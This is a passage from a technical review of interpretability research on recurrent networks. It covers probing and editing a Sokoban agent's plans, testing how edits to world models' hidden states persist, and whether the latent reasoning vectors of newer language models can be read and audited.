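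This score only measures how closely the plan matches the agent's behaviour, though Bush and colleagues take it as a measure of the plan's quality. An agent that immediately settled on a bad plan and carried it out would score perfectly.

Another of their experiments comes closer to measuring quality. In specially designed levels, a box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor that leads to another box and target. Pushing the near box onto the near target earns an immediate reward but permanently blocks the corridor. With a corridor of 2 squares, the agent solved at least half of the levels without standing still. With corridors of 6, 10 and 14 squares, it had to stand still for one, two and three steps, respectively, to solve at least half.

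In Bush and colleagues' examples from the longest corridors, the decoded plan starts with the bad push. A route then grows backward from the far end of the corridor. When it reaches the entrance, the plan changes to pushing the near box out of the way.

The agent has also apparently learned to walk in loops to gain time for planning. Early in a level, it often walks in a loop without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. On hard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the F1 of the decoded box plan rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during these loops, compared with 0.60 at matching times outside them. Holding the agent still for six steps beforehand removed about 75% of the early loops. When they retrained the agent with a waiting action that carried a smaller penalty than moving, waiting replaced many of the loops.

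### Changing the plan

To test whether the agent uses the plan, Bush and colleagues rewrote it. Each answer *k* that a probe can give has its own vector of 32 weights, $w_k$. Adding that vector to the memory-cell values $g_{x,y}$ at a square makes the probe more likely to read that answer there:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

They designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. In half of the levels the agent walks the route itself, and in the other half it pushes a box along it. At every step, they added the "never" vector to the squares of the short route. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent or the box had moved one step along it. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the interventions with random vectors of similar length.

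| Layer edited | Agent's route | Random vectors | Box's route | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% ± 32.7 | 56.2% | 31.5% ± 13.9 |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% ± 36.8 | 72.7% | 30.9% ± 25.8 |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% ± 37.9 | 80.6% | 4.1% ± 5.4 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations over five sets of random vectors, and some are larger than the averages. For the agent's route in layer 3, the five success rates average 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9, so at least one set must have succeeded more than two-thirds of the time. Almost any strong disturbance on the short path may make the agent avoid it, so a comparison with only one set of random vectors could have been very misleading. The clearest result is for box routes in layer 3, where the random vectors almost never worked.

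Interventions can also improve the agent's play. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a blockable corridor, none of which the agent solved without extra time. Adding vectors for stepping into the corridor, or for pushing the near box aside, let it solve levels it would otherwise have failed. This improvement is harder to explain as the effect of merely disturbing the agent, because the agent still had to complete the rest of the puzzle. In layer 2, however, where probes read box pushes best, the vector for pushing the box aside worked no better than a random one. Jiang's experiments on other networks also found that changing a variable did not work best where it could be read best.

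The success rates depend heavily on the levels. Bush and colleagues made their 200 levels of each route type by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. In the 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues intervened at ordinary moments in hard levels. They changed the hidden state just enough to raise the probe's score for a chosen direction to a set value, and set the scores for the other directions to zero. On average, this redirected a box 49.3% of the time and the agent 7.1% of the time.

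Some of those failures may reflect good play, because the agent seemed to resist pushes that would trap a box. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore calculated a best-case score, which counts an intervention as a success if any of the three other directions works without obviously trapping the box. By that measure, the success rates were 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the agent. When they stopped editing a poor plan, the agent usually worked out a better one and followed it. An edit can therefore fade because the agent corrects the plan, even if the edit changed the right part of the state.

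### Channels that hold the plan

A probe combines all the channels at a square. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that many single channels of the 2024 network can be read directly. In a box-right channel, for example, strong activity on a square means that the agent will push a box right from there. They inspected all 96 channels (32 in each layer) by hand and sorted them into groups:

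| What the channel shows | Number |
|---|---|
| Box moves in one direction | 20 |
| Agent moves in one direction | 10 |
| Moves in several directions | 29 |
| The agent's next action | 8 |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No clear pattern | 21 |

They call the 59 channels in the first three rows path channels. Short-term path channels store moves up to about ten steps ahead, and long-term ones store moves further ahead. When two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the later push until the earlier one is done, and then a short-term channel stores it. Bush and colleagues' labels cover only the next push from each square, so their probes were not trained to read the later one.

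To test whether the agent depends on these stored moves, Taufeeque and colleagues removed the channels' memory. At each step they set the chosen channels' previous values to zero and recomputed them from the previous observation alone. The channels could still take part in the current computation but couldn't carry anything over from earlier steps. Removing memory from all 59 path channels cut the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Since 59 channels can hold more information than 37, they also tried 37 path channels chosen at random, which cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

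The drop in the solve rate shows that the agent relies on carrying its plan forward, even though it sees the whole board at every step and could in principle recompute the plan each time. Being able to read the plan with a probe would not have shown this alone. The 2024 paper also describes a network with no memory, whose box plans a probe could read with an F1 of 84.5%. That network recomputed its plan at every step, and the plan didn't improve over time.

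In *Path Channels*, Taufeeque and colleagues also edited channels directly to make the agent take a different action, and compared the success rates with those of the earlier probes:

| Part of the plan edited | Through channels | Through a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Box moves | 86.3% ± 2.1 | 82.5% ± 2.5 |
| Agent moves | 53.2% ± 2.1 | 20.7% ± 0.7 |

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes had put some weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan. The result for agent moves supports this, but the margins of error for box moves overlap. The comparison also may not be quite fair, because the probe figures are the best-case scores from the hard levels, while *Path Channels* uses medium-difficulty levels unless it states otherwise. They say the scores for agent moves are lower because the test included moments when the agent was pushing a box, and the agent channels matter only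 when it isn't.

### How the weights build and prune a route

Individual channels represent the moves, so the weights between channels show how a plan grows. These weights form kernels, small grids that determine how activity on one square affects nearby squares at the next update.

Suppose a box must move four squares right to reach a target. In the finished plan, the box-right channel is active on the box's square and the next three. In an idealised version of this process, signals from the image first activate the box's square and the square just before the target. At the next update, a forward kernel extends the route one square right from the box, and a backward kernel extends it one square left from the square before the target, which joins the two pieces and completes the plan.

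Other kernels pass activity from one direction's channel to another's, which lets a route turn a corner. Their weights are smaller, so a route tends to go straight until something blocks it. Walls, boxes and targets add negative activity that stops a route from growing through them.

Negative activity also prunes failed routes, since the same kernels that extend a route can carry negative values back along it. In one 20-by-20 level, the route growing backward from the target passed a possible turn and ran into a wall. Negative activity then spread back from the wall and weakened the failed route until a new route from the earlier turn took over and connected with the one growing from the box. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the values at the wall to be positive, the plan went through the wall.

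They repeated this test on 512 levels, at moments when part of a route was about to fade next to a square with negative activity. Making that activity positive kept the route from fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones. They suggest that negative activity in the short-term channels also has other functions.

One of those functions is choosing between routes. Short-term channels for different directions suppress one another on the same square, so if one is slightly stronger, the others soon become inactive. In a level with two equally good routes, removing the kernels connecting the box-down and box-right channels left both routes active.

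This description simplifies the network. The forward and backward patterns are averages over many kernels, and most individual kernels differ from them, often by a shift of a square or two. But Taufeeque and colleagues found similar path channels and kernels in four more networks they trained from different random starting weights, so the scheme is not specific to one training run.

### A 40-by-40 board

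An account of how a network works should predict how it will fail. The agent trained only on 10-by-10 boards, including the outer walls. Its ConvLSTM can run on a board of any size, but the agent's last stage, which chooses the action, can't, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that stage with a small probe. The probe agreed with the original stage 77.9% of the time on medium-difficulty levels.

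The agent could then solve the level with the misleading turning at 20 by 20 but not at 40 by 40, because activity in the path channels weakened as a route grew and the plan could not extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. Multiplying the recurrent kernels by 1.2 kept the activity strong enough for the agent to solve the 40-by-40 version. The main text gives the factor as 1.4, but the appendix reports that 1.4 trapped the plan in a loop. On a different design, a zigzag of long lanes, multiplying by 1.2 raised the largest board the agent could solve from 15 by 15 to 25 by 25.

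The repair supports the diagnosis that routes fade with distance. It is weaker evidence about the path channels, because it changed the recurrent kernels of every channel, and strengthening only the path channels' kernels did not work as well.

### What the audit leaves unexplained

The 21 channels without a label are the most obvious gap. Taufeeque and colleagues describe them as not very useful, but did not test them separately. Removing the memory of all 37 non-path channels still reduced the agent's solve rate by a tenth.

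The labels they did assign are also approximate. They tried to reproduce each channel's activity from a weighted sum of what is on the board and what the agent later does. For the box channels, the average correlation with the real activity was 0.66, which accounts for about 44% of the variation, compared with a correlation of 0.21 using the board alone. They consider 0.66 a lower limit, since a weighted sum of yes-or-no facts can't capture a plan that strengthens gradually or a route that the agent considered and rejected.

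Some of the agent's behaviour has no explanation yet. It sometimes pushes one box part of the way, works on another and then returns to the first, and the known kernels don't determine when it switches. Moving the agent's starting position by one square can also change which plan it chooses, for no apparent reason.

The network's design made much of this work easier. Each board square has its own place in the hidden state, so the researchers knew where to look for a plan about that square. The network's gates also act on each channel separately, which makes a single channel more likely to have its own meaning. An ordinary LSTM or GRU has no such layout, so an auditor looking for a route would have to search the whole hidden vector, and the route might not be linearly readable. Bush and colleagues found similar plans in DRCs with other numbers of layers and ticks, and in a network without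 recurrence, but those networks also keep a separate set of numbers for each board square.

### Whether the agent plans

Bush and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions. They count an agent as planning if it forms such sequences, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. A DRC has no separate world model, but this definition doesn't require one.

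The probes and interventions are strong evidence that the agent forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates those plans is weaker. Bush and colleagues rely mainly on examples in which a decoded plan changes after it reaches an obstacle, or when two boxes are heading for the same target. The plan also doesn't always change when it should. In some levels where they removed a wall partway through, the agent kept to its old route instead of taking the new shortcut.

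The pruning mechanism in *Path Channels* is further evidence that the agent plans. A route that would push a box into a wall acquires negative activity and disappears before the agent acts on it. This is a simple way of predicting a plan's consequence and rejecting the plan, so "planning" is a reasonable word for what the agent does under Bush and colleagues' definition.

It is less clear whether the agent also searches. The 2024 paper defines search as generating several plans, evaluating the predicted outcome of each and choosing the one with the highest value. It concluded with low confidence that the agent does not search, partly because the researchers found no value attached to individual plans. *Path Channels* later showed that two routes can be active at once and compete, but the agent doesn't seem to choose between them by their value.

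In one test, Taufeeque and colleagues wrote two unfinished routes into the hidden state, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The agent took the longer route, although every extra step would reduce its reward. When they left the longer route three squares short instead, the agent took the shorter one. It normally prefers short routes only because they usually connect to the target first.

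## Editing a world model's state and checking its later predictions

The Sokoban agent sees the whole board before every move, so it can repair a plan that an experimenter has damaged. A world model running on its own predictions can't do this, because it computes each state from the previous one and receives no new observations. If an experimenter edits the state once and lets the model run, the model's update determines what happens to the edit. A claim about what the edited numbers represent therefore has to hold for later predictions as well as the current one.

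### How a correct edit can spoil later predictions

Suppose a world model tracks a ball with two numbers, position and velocity. At each step it adds the velocity to the position and outputs the position. The ball is at 10 and moves 1 unit per step, but the model's state is (8, 2). An experimenter corrects the position to 10 and leaves the velocity at 2.

| Step | True position | Unedited prediction | Edited prediction |
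|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| 1 | 11 | 10 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 14 |
| 3 | 13 | 14 | 16 |

The edit removes an error of 2 at step 0, but over the next three steps the edited predictions are off by a total of 6, compared with 2 for the unedited ones. Before the edit, the position was too low and the velocity too high, so the two errors partly cancelled. If the model instead kept a second copy of the position and recomputed the first from it at every step, the correction would be overwritten by step 1. Both edits would get a perfect score if they were checked only at step 0.

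In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) measured only this immediate effect. The study covers two world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. Neither model has a recurrent hidden state. IRIS is a transformer that predicts images as sequences of codes, and DIAMOND generates each frame by gradually removing noise. A linear probe on IRIS predicted the ball's horizontal position in Breakout with an $R^2$ of 0.85, while a probe on the raw pixels did worse than a constant guess. Both probes scored above 0.99 for the paddle's position and the score, so those two results are little evidence of what the model learned.

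Zhang then shifted IRIS's internal activity along each probe's direction. Larger shifts changed the predictions more, with a correlation of at least 0.96. But larger shifts in almost any direction would probably do the same, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. The measure also captures only how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved the right way.

### Paired rollouts

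RolloutFaith, a test that Yao and colleagues published in September 2026, compares two rollouts of a world model that differ only in a single edit. The model first reads some real frames and then predicts four steps on its own. At the next step, the experimenters edit the model's internal activity in one copy of the run and leave the other unchanged. Both copies then predict eight more steps using the same actions and random numbers, because different random numbers would make them diverge even without an edit.

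The experimenters score both copies against the real frames that followed the same actions. If *q*(*h*) is the quality of the prediction *h* steps after the edit, on a scale from 0 to 100, then

$$\text{immediate gain} = q_{\text{edited}}(0) - q_{\text{unedited}}(0)$$

$$\text{sustained gain} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{h=1}^{8}\left[q_{\text{edited}}(h) - q_{\text{unedited}}(h)\right]$$

Both are averages over many runs, and the second leaves out the occasional frame that can't be scored. In the ball example, the immediate gain would be positive and the sustained gain negative.

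The three tasks used different measures of prediction quality, so gains on different tasks are not comparable. For CartPole, the measure is the overlap between the predicted and real outlines of the cart and pole. For Crafter, a survival game on a grid, it is how often the predicted squares have the right contents. For CoinRun, a platform game, it is how accurately the predicted image separates solid ground from empty space.

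Of the three world models, only DreamerV3 is recurrent. It has the two-part state described at the start, a GRU vector joined to a randomly sampled one. STORM is a transformer that keeps a cache of its earlier activity, and DIAMOND uses only the last four frames.

### Copying in the right activity

Reference activation patching replaces the model's activity at a chosen point with the activity that the same model computes from the real observation. It shows whether changing the activity there can improve the model's predictions at all. It isn't a practical way to repair predictions, because the experimenter needs the right activity in advance. In DreamerV3, the edit replaces the 512 numbers that set the probabilities for the sampled vector and leaves the recurrent vector unchanged.

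Yao and colleagues compared this reference edit with ten fitted editors. A fitted editor receives a description of what the current frame should show, but has to work out the change in activity from what it learned on 15 to 36 training events per task. Some editors push the activity along a probe's direction, while others learn a small set of directions or train a small network. These are the gains in percentage points:

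| Model | Task | Reference, immediate | Reference, sustained | Best fitted editor, sustained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Crafter | 2.71 | 1.24 | 0.32 |
| DreamerV3 | CartPole | 0.52 | 0.92 | 3.22 |
| DreamerV3 | CoinRun | 1.06 | 1.20 | 0.38 |
| STORM | Crafter | 8.32 | 3.62 | 2.06 |
| STORM | CartPole | 12.05 | 8.90 | 0.66 |
| STORM | CoinRun | 6.17 | 3.35 | 0.44 |
| DIAMOND | Crafter | 15.23 | 10.76 | 0.31 |
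| DIAMOND | CartPole | 5.97 | 9.01 | 0.32 |
| DIAMOND | CoinRun | 7.62 | 4.14 | 2.25 |

The reference edit improved later predictions in all nine combinations and beat the best fitted editor in eight, although its lead for STORM on Crafter could be due to chance. Its average gain over eight steps was smaller than its gain at the first step after the edit in five combinations and larger in the other four.

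One CoinRun rollout by STORM shows why the unedited copy is necessary. The reference edit raised terrain accuracy from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy was 70.0% in the edited rollout and 61.3% in the unedited copy, so more than a third of the original gain remained. Without the unedited copy, the edit would seem to have failed, because 70.0% is below the accuracy before the edit. Yao and colleagues picked this rollout because it showed a visible repair followed by a decline, and its gains are much larger than STORM's average on CoinRun.

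DreamerV3 gained the least from the reference edit on every task. On CoinRun, at least, the edit had fewer errors to correct, since DreamerV3's terrain accuracy on development levels was already 94.2% without it, compared with 82.1% for DIAMOND.

On DreamerV3's CartPole predictions, three fitted editors beat the reference edit, two of them by less than 0.2 points. The best, LoReFT, learns to change the activity within a few directions. Its sustained gain was 3.22 points, and it was the same when the experimenters requested no change to the predicted image, so the improvement didn't depend on the request. LoReFT may have learned a general correction for an error that DreamerV3 often makes on CartPole. If so, its success doesn't show that those directions represent what the request describes.

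Elsewhere, fitted editors failed for different reasons. On Crafter, LoReFT's edits to DIAMOND were too small. When the experimenters shrank the reference edit to the same size, the reference edit's sustained gain fell from 10.76 points to 0.48. On CartPole, LoReFT's edits to STORM were large enough but went in the wrong direction. They gained 0.59 points, while a reference edit of the same size gained 10.02.

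Many edits that worked in development failed on the test episodes. Of 90 combinations of editor, model and task, 68 had a lower sustained gain on the test episodes than in development, and 25 went from improving later predictions to making them worse. One editor moved DIAMOND's activity toward recorded examples that matched the request. On CartPole, it had a sustained gain of 3.8 points in development but made later predictions 2.9 points worse on the test episodes.

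Yao and colleagues also trained LoReFT on the four predictions after the edit instead of on the edited prediction. Its sustained gain improved in five of the nine combinations, most clearly for DIAMOND on CartPole, where it rose from 0.32 to 3.24 points. For DIAMOND on CoinRun, a gain of 0.39 points became a loss of 1.17.

### Which part of the state carries the edit

To find out how an edit's effect persists, Yao and colleagues used component restoration. One step after the edit, they reset one part of the edited model's state to its value in the unedited copy and let the rollout continue. If the later gain disappears, that part was carrying it. For the reference edit on CartPole, the average gains over steps 9 to 24 were:

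| Model | Gain with nothing reset | Lost by resetting the newest sample or frame | Lost by resetting the memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 1.22 | 0.14 | 1.10 |
| STORM | 5.54 | 3.10 | 2.80 |
| DIAMOND | 12.88 | 14.09 | 0.91 |

"Memory" here means the recurrent vector in DreamerV3, the cache in STORM and the three older frames in DIAMOND. In DreamerV3, the edit changed only the sampled vector, but a step later the recurrent vector carried about 90% of the lasting effect. The edit reached the recurrent vector because the sampled vector is an input to the recurrent update. An auditor who watched only the sampled vector would lose track of the edit.

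Resetting one part also creates a mixed state that the model might never reach on its own, and this mismatch could itself do damage. To check this, Yao and colleagues made random edits of the same size and reset the same parts. In DreamerV3 on CartPole, resetting the memory after a random edit made the result only 0.15 points worse, so the mismatch explains little of the 1.10 points. They ran this check for only three of the nine combinations of model and task.

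### Redirecting a rollout with four numbers

DreamerV3's predictions are images, which makes it hard to say what an edit should have changed. In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) use a simpler setting, in which two discs move around a square arena and bounce off the walls and each other. A GRU-based world model with a hidden state of 192 numbers receives the discs' slightly noisy positions and velocities and predicts where they will go. Liu and Chen ask what would happen if one disc had a different horizontal or vertical velocity at step 7, and use a simulator to compute the true answer.

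They first show the model 1,024 pairs of histories that are identical except for that velocity in the last observation. The difference between the two hidden states in each pair is the change that the model itself makes when it sees a different velocity. A singular value decomposition then finds the few directions that best account for these differences. A linear map, fitted to the same pairs, takes the discs' current state and the requested velocity change and returns a coefficient for each direction. With four directions, the edit is

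$$h' = h + U_4\,c$$

where the columns of $U_4$ are the directions and *c* holds the four coefficients. The experimenters add this once, and the model then predicts 12 steps without further observations or edits.

Edits using one or two directions failed, and Liu and Chen next tried four. They then held the procedure fixed and repeated it on three newly trained networks, each with its own directions. To pass, a network had to meet every criterion in at least 80% of test cases, both when no collision occurred and when the edit altered a path that included a collision. Two networks passed. The third met the criteria in 97.3% of cases with collisions but only 71.1% of those without. Random edits of the same size failed in all three networks, and edits aimed at the wrong disc also failed.

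The directions and map fitted at step 7 also worked unchanged at steps 5, 6, 8 and 9, in two of the three networks at each step. They could change both velocity components of a disc at once, although the map had been fitted only to single changes.

Liu and Chen tried to edit the disc's position. The intended edit passed the basic rollout test in all three networks, but so did the controls, a random edit and no edit at all, so Liu and Chen don't count the position edit as a success. The test may have been too lenient to detect whether the disc had moved, since the largest requested shift was 0.2 in an arena about 10 units wide.

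The velocity result is strong evidence that the model's predictions depend on what the edit changes. But the networks had also trained on trajectories with altered velocities, which may have made the edits easier. Four directions were enough to change the velocity, but the model doesn't necessarily store its whole state, or even the velocity, in four numbers.

### Following an edit as it moves

In their sequel, *Compact but Moving* (2026), Chen and Liu traced what happens to such an edit after it enters the network. They subtracted the unedited hidden state from the edited one at each later step and measured where the difference lay.

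To predict where it should go, they used the Jacobian, a table of how much a small change in each hidden number now would alter every hidden number at the next step. Multiplying an edit by the Jacobian gives its approximate form one step later, and repeating this with the Jacobian of each new step follows it further:

$$\delta_k \approx J_{k-1} \cdots J_1 J_0\, \delta_0$$

where $\delta_0$ is the original edit and $\delta_k$ is the difference it makes after *k* steps. In the ball example, raising the velocity by 1 is the edit (0, 1). A step later it has also moved the position by 1, so it is (1, 1), and then (2, 1) and (3, 1). Measured by squared length, the share that lies along the original direction falls from 100% to 50%, 20% and 10%. All of it lies along the direction that the Jacobians predict.

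Chen and Liu applied the same calculation to the four directions in $U_4$, using Jacobians from the unedited run. The ranges cover three networks:

| Steps after the edit | Share in the original four directions | Share in the four transported directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8–13.7% | 86.9–97.4% |
| 12 | 1.4–10.6% | 87.8–98.3% |

Four randomly chosen directions out of 192 would contain about 2% of the difference on average, so the original directions can be little better than random ones for locating the edit after one step. The transported directions still contain most of the difference after 12 steps, but they vary from run to run because the Jacobians depend on the hidden state.

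The transported edit also keeps its effect. Chen and Liu used the Jacobians to predict the edit at a later step, added it to the unedited state at that step, and let the model run. They scored the result from 0 (no better than the unedited run) to 1 (as good as the original edit), with higher scores possible. Across nine networks, each tested with and without collisions, the medians ranged from 0.74 to 1.03, and 17 of the 18 were above 0.85. Three LSTMs gave similar results (0.89 to 0.99), although their initial edits came from the hidden state after the altered observation rather than from a fitted map.

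A probe fitted at one moment reads a fixed weighted sum of the hidden numbers, so it may miss an edit that has moved. Whether it does depends on why the edit's share in the original directions fell. In the ball example, a velocity probe still reads the edit correctly at step 3, because only the position has changed. But if the update rotates a two-number state by a quarter turn, a change to the first number is entirely in the second number one step later, and a probe on the first number shows no effect from the edit, although nothing has been lost.

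Chen and Liu didn't fit probes, so their percentages don't show which of these happens in their networks. An auditor would have to test the probe again at each later step, or use the Jacobians to predict where the edit will be and look for it there. The earlier finding that one set of directions works at several steps is consistent with this, because it concerned new edits to states that had just received an observation. Here, the same edit is moving through later states.

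The Jacobians are exact only for very small changes. For the full-size edit, a single linear prediction of its effect on the next eight outputs was off by 19% to 116% of the actual change, depending on the network and the type of case. An error above 100% is worse than predicting no change. The errors were larger when the edit changed a collision.

### A direction for "confusion"

Aadithiyan (2026), in *Reading the Room*, looked for a direction that represents whether the model's recent predictions have been wrong. The model is a small DreamerV3 with a recurrent vector of 256 numbers, trained to predict a cart with a pole that has to swing upright. At each step, it computes probabilities for the sampled vector before it receives the new observation, then revises them afterwards. The size of the revision measures surprise.

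Aadithiyan trained a linear probe on the recurrent vector to detect whether surprise was above its median. The probe's score correlated more strongly with a count of recent surprising steps, in which each step counts 5% less than the one after it ($R^2$ = 0.80), than with current surprise alone ($R^2$ = 0.52). The probe's direction therefore seems to reflect a run of bad predictions, which Aadithiyan calls confusion, more than a single surprise.

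Deleting this direction from the recurrent vector lowered the probe's score by 0.586. For comparison, Aadithiyan deleted 50 random directions, which changed the score by 0.001 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.026. A large difference was almost guaranteed, because the probe reads along the direction that the edit deletes, while a random direction in 256 dimensions hardly overlaps with it.

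The later steps are more informative because the network could have restored the deleted value by then. After 1, 5 and 10 steps, 81%, 60% and 50% of the effect remained, far more than for any random direction. A second method replaced the value along the direction with one from a different, otherwise similar real state, to avoid creating an artificial state. Its effect on the probe also lasted.

Aadithiyan concludes that the model uses the direction, partly because deleting it flipped 82% of the decisions about when to check a real observation, compared with 25% for random directions. But those decisions come from applying a threshold to the probe's score, so they aren't independent evidence. Deleting the direction had no more effect than deleting random ones on two measures that didn't involve the probe: how far imagined rollouts drifted from reality, and how well the model reconstructed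 the next observation. The results therefore show that the information is present and persists, but not that the model uses it to make predictions.

Aadithiyan also tested whether the probe detects more than current surprise, by comparing two groups of states with similar surprise but a ninefold difference in the model's reconstruction error. Given one state from each group, the probe gave the higher score to the one with the larger error 72% of the time. Disagreement among five separately trained models did so 55% of the time. The paper's abstract describes this as below chance, but chance is 50%. The probe scored 62% to 67% on a task with a reaching arm. On a pendulum task it scored 32% to 40%, so it more often gave the higher score to the state with the smaller error.

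### Real and imagined effects of an action

An experimenter can also test a world model without editing its state, by changing an action in both the real environment and the model and comparing the effects. A model trained on recorded data may not learn these effects correctly, for example when a hidden cause influences both the agent's choices and what happens next. *Do-JEPA* (2026) therefore uses a simulator to generate pairs of futures under different actions but with the same starting state, history and noise, so any difference between them is due to the action.

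*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) applies a similar comparison to trained models in three stages. The first checks whether a fixed readout can recover a quantity, such as a simulated runner's speed, from the model's encoding of real states. The second applies the changed actions in the environment and checks whether the readout can detect their real effect. The third compares that effect with the one the model predicts, and is run only if both checks succeed. Without those checks, a poor result could be due to a bad readout rather than bad predictions.

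Here are the $R^2$ values for effects five steps ahead. A value below zero is worse than predicting that the action makes no difference.

| Task and model | Readout of the real effect | Imagined effect |
|---|---|---|
| Runner's speed, three LeWorldModel networks | 0.13 to 0.20 | −6.33 to −3.36 |
| Runner's speed, five PreJEPA networks | about 0.39 | −0.01 to 0.06 |
| Spinning an object with a finger, three LeWorldModel networks | 0.73 to 0.79 | −0.87, 0.29 and 0.37 |

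LeWorldModel and PreJEPA both predict image features rather than images. In every network, the readout was less accurate on the imagined outcome than on the real one. Severe failures occurred in all three LeWorldModel networks on the runner, in one of three on the finger task, and in none of the PreJEPA networks. The large negative numbers on the runner are weaker evidence than they appear, because the readout barely detected the real effect.

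Comparing predicted and real features overall would not have revealed LeWorldModel's failure on the runner. The action changed the predicted features in roughly the right direction (cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89 with the real change). But the part of the change that affected the speed readout was 1.7 to 2.6 times too large and almost unrelated to the action's real effect on speed.

Accurate reward predictions can be misleading too. Across five sizes of another world model, TD-MPC2, the error in predicted rewards was small and nearly constant. Errors in other task variables varied more, and agents with larger errors in these variables earned less reward. All five models used the same training recipe and task, so this evidence is only suggestive. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) concludes more broadly that current training objectives fail to produce faithful models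 of an environment's dynamics.

Vakalis also looked for the part of the state that carries the tested quantity in DreamerV3, the recurrent model in the study. Vakalis could read the quantity from the probabilities that the model computes after seeing an observation, but not from the sampled vector or the recurrent vector. This result is compatible with Yao and colleagues' experiments, in which the recurrent vector carried edits forward. DreamerV3 computes its recurrent vector from the previous step, before it takes in the new observation, so the vector may not contain the newest information yet. An auditor could therefore fail to read the quantity from the recurrent vector at one step and still find that later predictions depend on that vector. Vakalis did not test whether DreamerV3 imagines the effects of actions correctly.

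## Language models that reason in recurrent hidden states

DreamerV3 has to carry anything it retains between steps in its state. An ordinary transformer language model doesn't, because it can look back over all the text so far, including its own output. It works through a long problem by writing down intermediate results and reading them again later. People can also read this written reasoning, called a chain of thought. Some newer language models do part of the work in vectors that nobody can read directly, so an auditor has to test claims about those vectors, as with any other hidden state.

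### Three kinds of recurrence

A transformer stores separate entries for every earlier token (a word or part of a word), so its memory grows with the text. State-space models such as Mamba and linear-attention models such as RWKV combine the earlier tokens into a state of fixed size. In a simple version, each layer computes

$$S_t = \lambda S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad y_t = S_t q_t$$

where $v_t$ is the value to store, the key $k_t$ determines where it goes, the query $q_t$ looks something up, and λ sets how much of the old state survives. Suppose λ is 1 and keys have two numbers. Storing 5 under the key (1, 0) and 3 under (0, 1) gives the state (5, 3), and the query (1, 0) returns 5. Storing 4 under (0.6, 0.8) changes the state to (7.4, 6.2), and the same query now returns 7.4. A transformer would have kept the three entries apart.

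This design is the closest of the three to a recurrent agent because its state holds nearly everything the model retains of earlier text. Jiang did not test this state in the experiments on Mamba.

Looped models run the same layers several times on each token. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, write such a model as

$$F^{(T)} = \text{output} \circ \underbrace{M \circ \cdots \circ M}_{T \text{ times}} \circ \text{input}$$

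where *M* is the whole stack of layers. The recurrent vector passes from one loop to the next while the model processes a single token.

In the third design, which includes the models Coconut and CODI, the model's last vector becomes its next input in place of a written word. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) defines the step as

$$h_t = F(x, e_1, \ldots, e_t), \qquad e_{t+1} = g(h_t)$$

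where *x* is the prompt, the *e*'s are the vectors fed back so far, and *g* either leaves the vector alone or applies a learned function. After a number of these latent steps, the model goes back to writing.

Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes comparing designs by how much sequential computation they can do without producing anything readable. An auditor can calculate this from the design before training. Counting layers gives a rough estimate. An ordinary transformer with 48 layers can do 48 steps in a row before it has to write a token. Looping through the layers four times raises this to 192, and feeding four vectors back in before writing a token raises it to 240 (five passes of 48). A state-space model stays at 48, because each layer's state affects only that layer and the ones above it.

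Looped models and models that feed vectors back can usually still reread the question, so they may get the right answer without the original hidden vector. Copying the whole vector from one run to another is therefore informative in these models, although it proved almost nothing in the T-maze.

### Inside an 8-billion-parameter model

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence*, built a model called Switch from the language model Qwen3-8B. Switch writes one marker to begin a block of latent steps and another to end it. They first trained it to put these markers around stretches of written reasoning where the original model's next-token predictions were uncertain. They then gradually replaced the text between the markers with vectors fed back into the model, and finally used reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct answers.

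Switch solved 79.3% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard mathematics test, while the best earlier design of this type solved 53.6%. But Switch wrote 1,721 tokens per problem, compared with about 12 for the earlier design. A version that reasoned only in text wrote 2,079 tokens per problem and solved 80.6%, so Switch probably still does most of its reasoning in text.

Yang and colleagues report that reinforcement learning raised accuracy on problems with latent steps from 66.7% to 79.3%. But 79.3% is also the overall score of their best training run. In the run they analysed in detail, accuracy on those problems rose only from 66.7% to 67.8%.

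To read the latent vectors, Yang and colleagues used the logit lens, which multiplies a vector by the matrix that normally turns the model's last vector into scores for each word. The closing marker ranked first at every latent step. On one trigonometry problem, the first step's list also included "inverse", "arc" and "angle". These words match the topic, which is plain from the question, but none is an intermediate result. In runs that ended in a correct answer, the closing marker had an average probability of 0.9998 at the first step, leaving 0.0002 for all other words combined. They warn against treating the decoded words as a faithful record of the reasoning.

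Another test used linear probes to predict whether the next token would be the opening marker. Accuracy rose from 53% at 24 layers before the end, near the 50% expected by chance, to 91.9% at the last layer, or 88.4% after reinforcement learning. The next token is a clear, observable outcome, but the last-layer accuracy is weak evidence because the model itself computes the marker's score as a weighted sum of that layer's values. The probes also concern only when the model starts latent reasoning, not what it computes during that reasoning.

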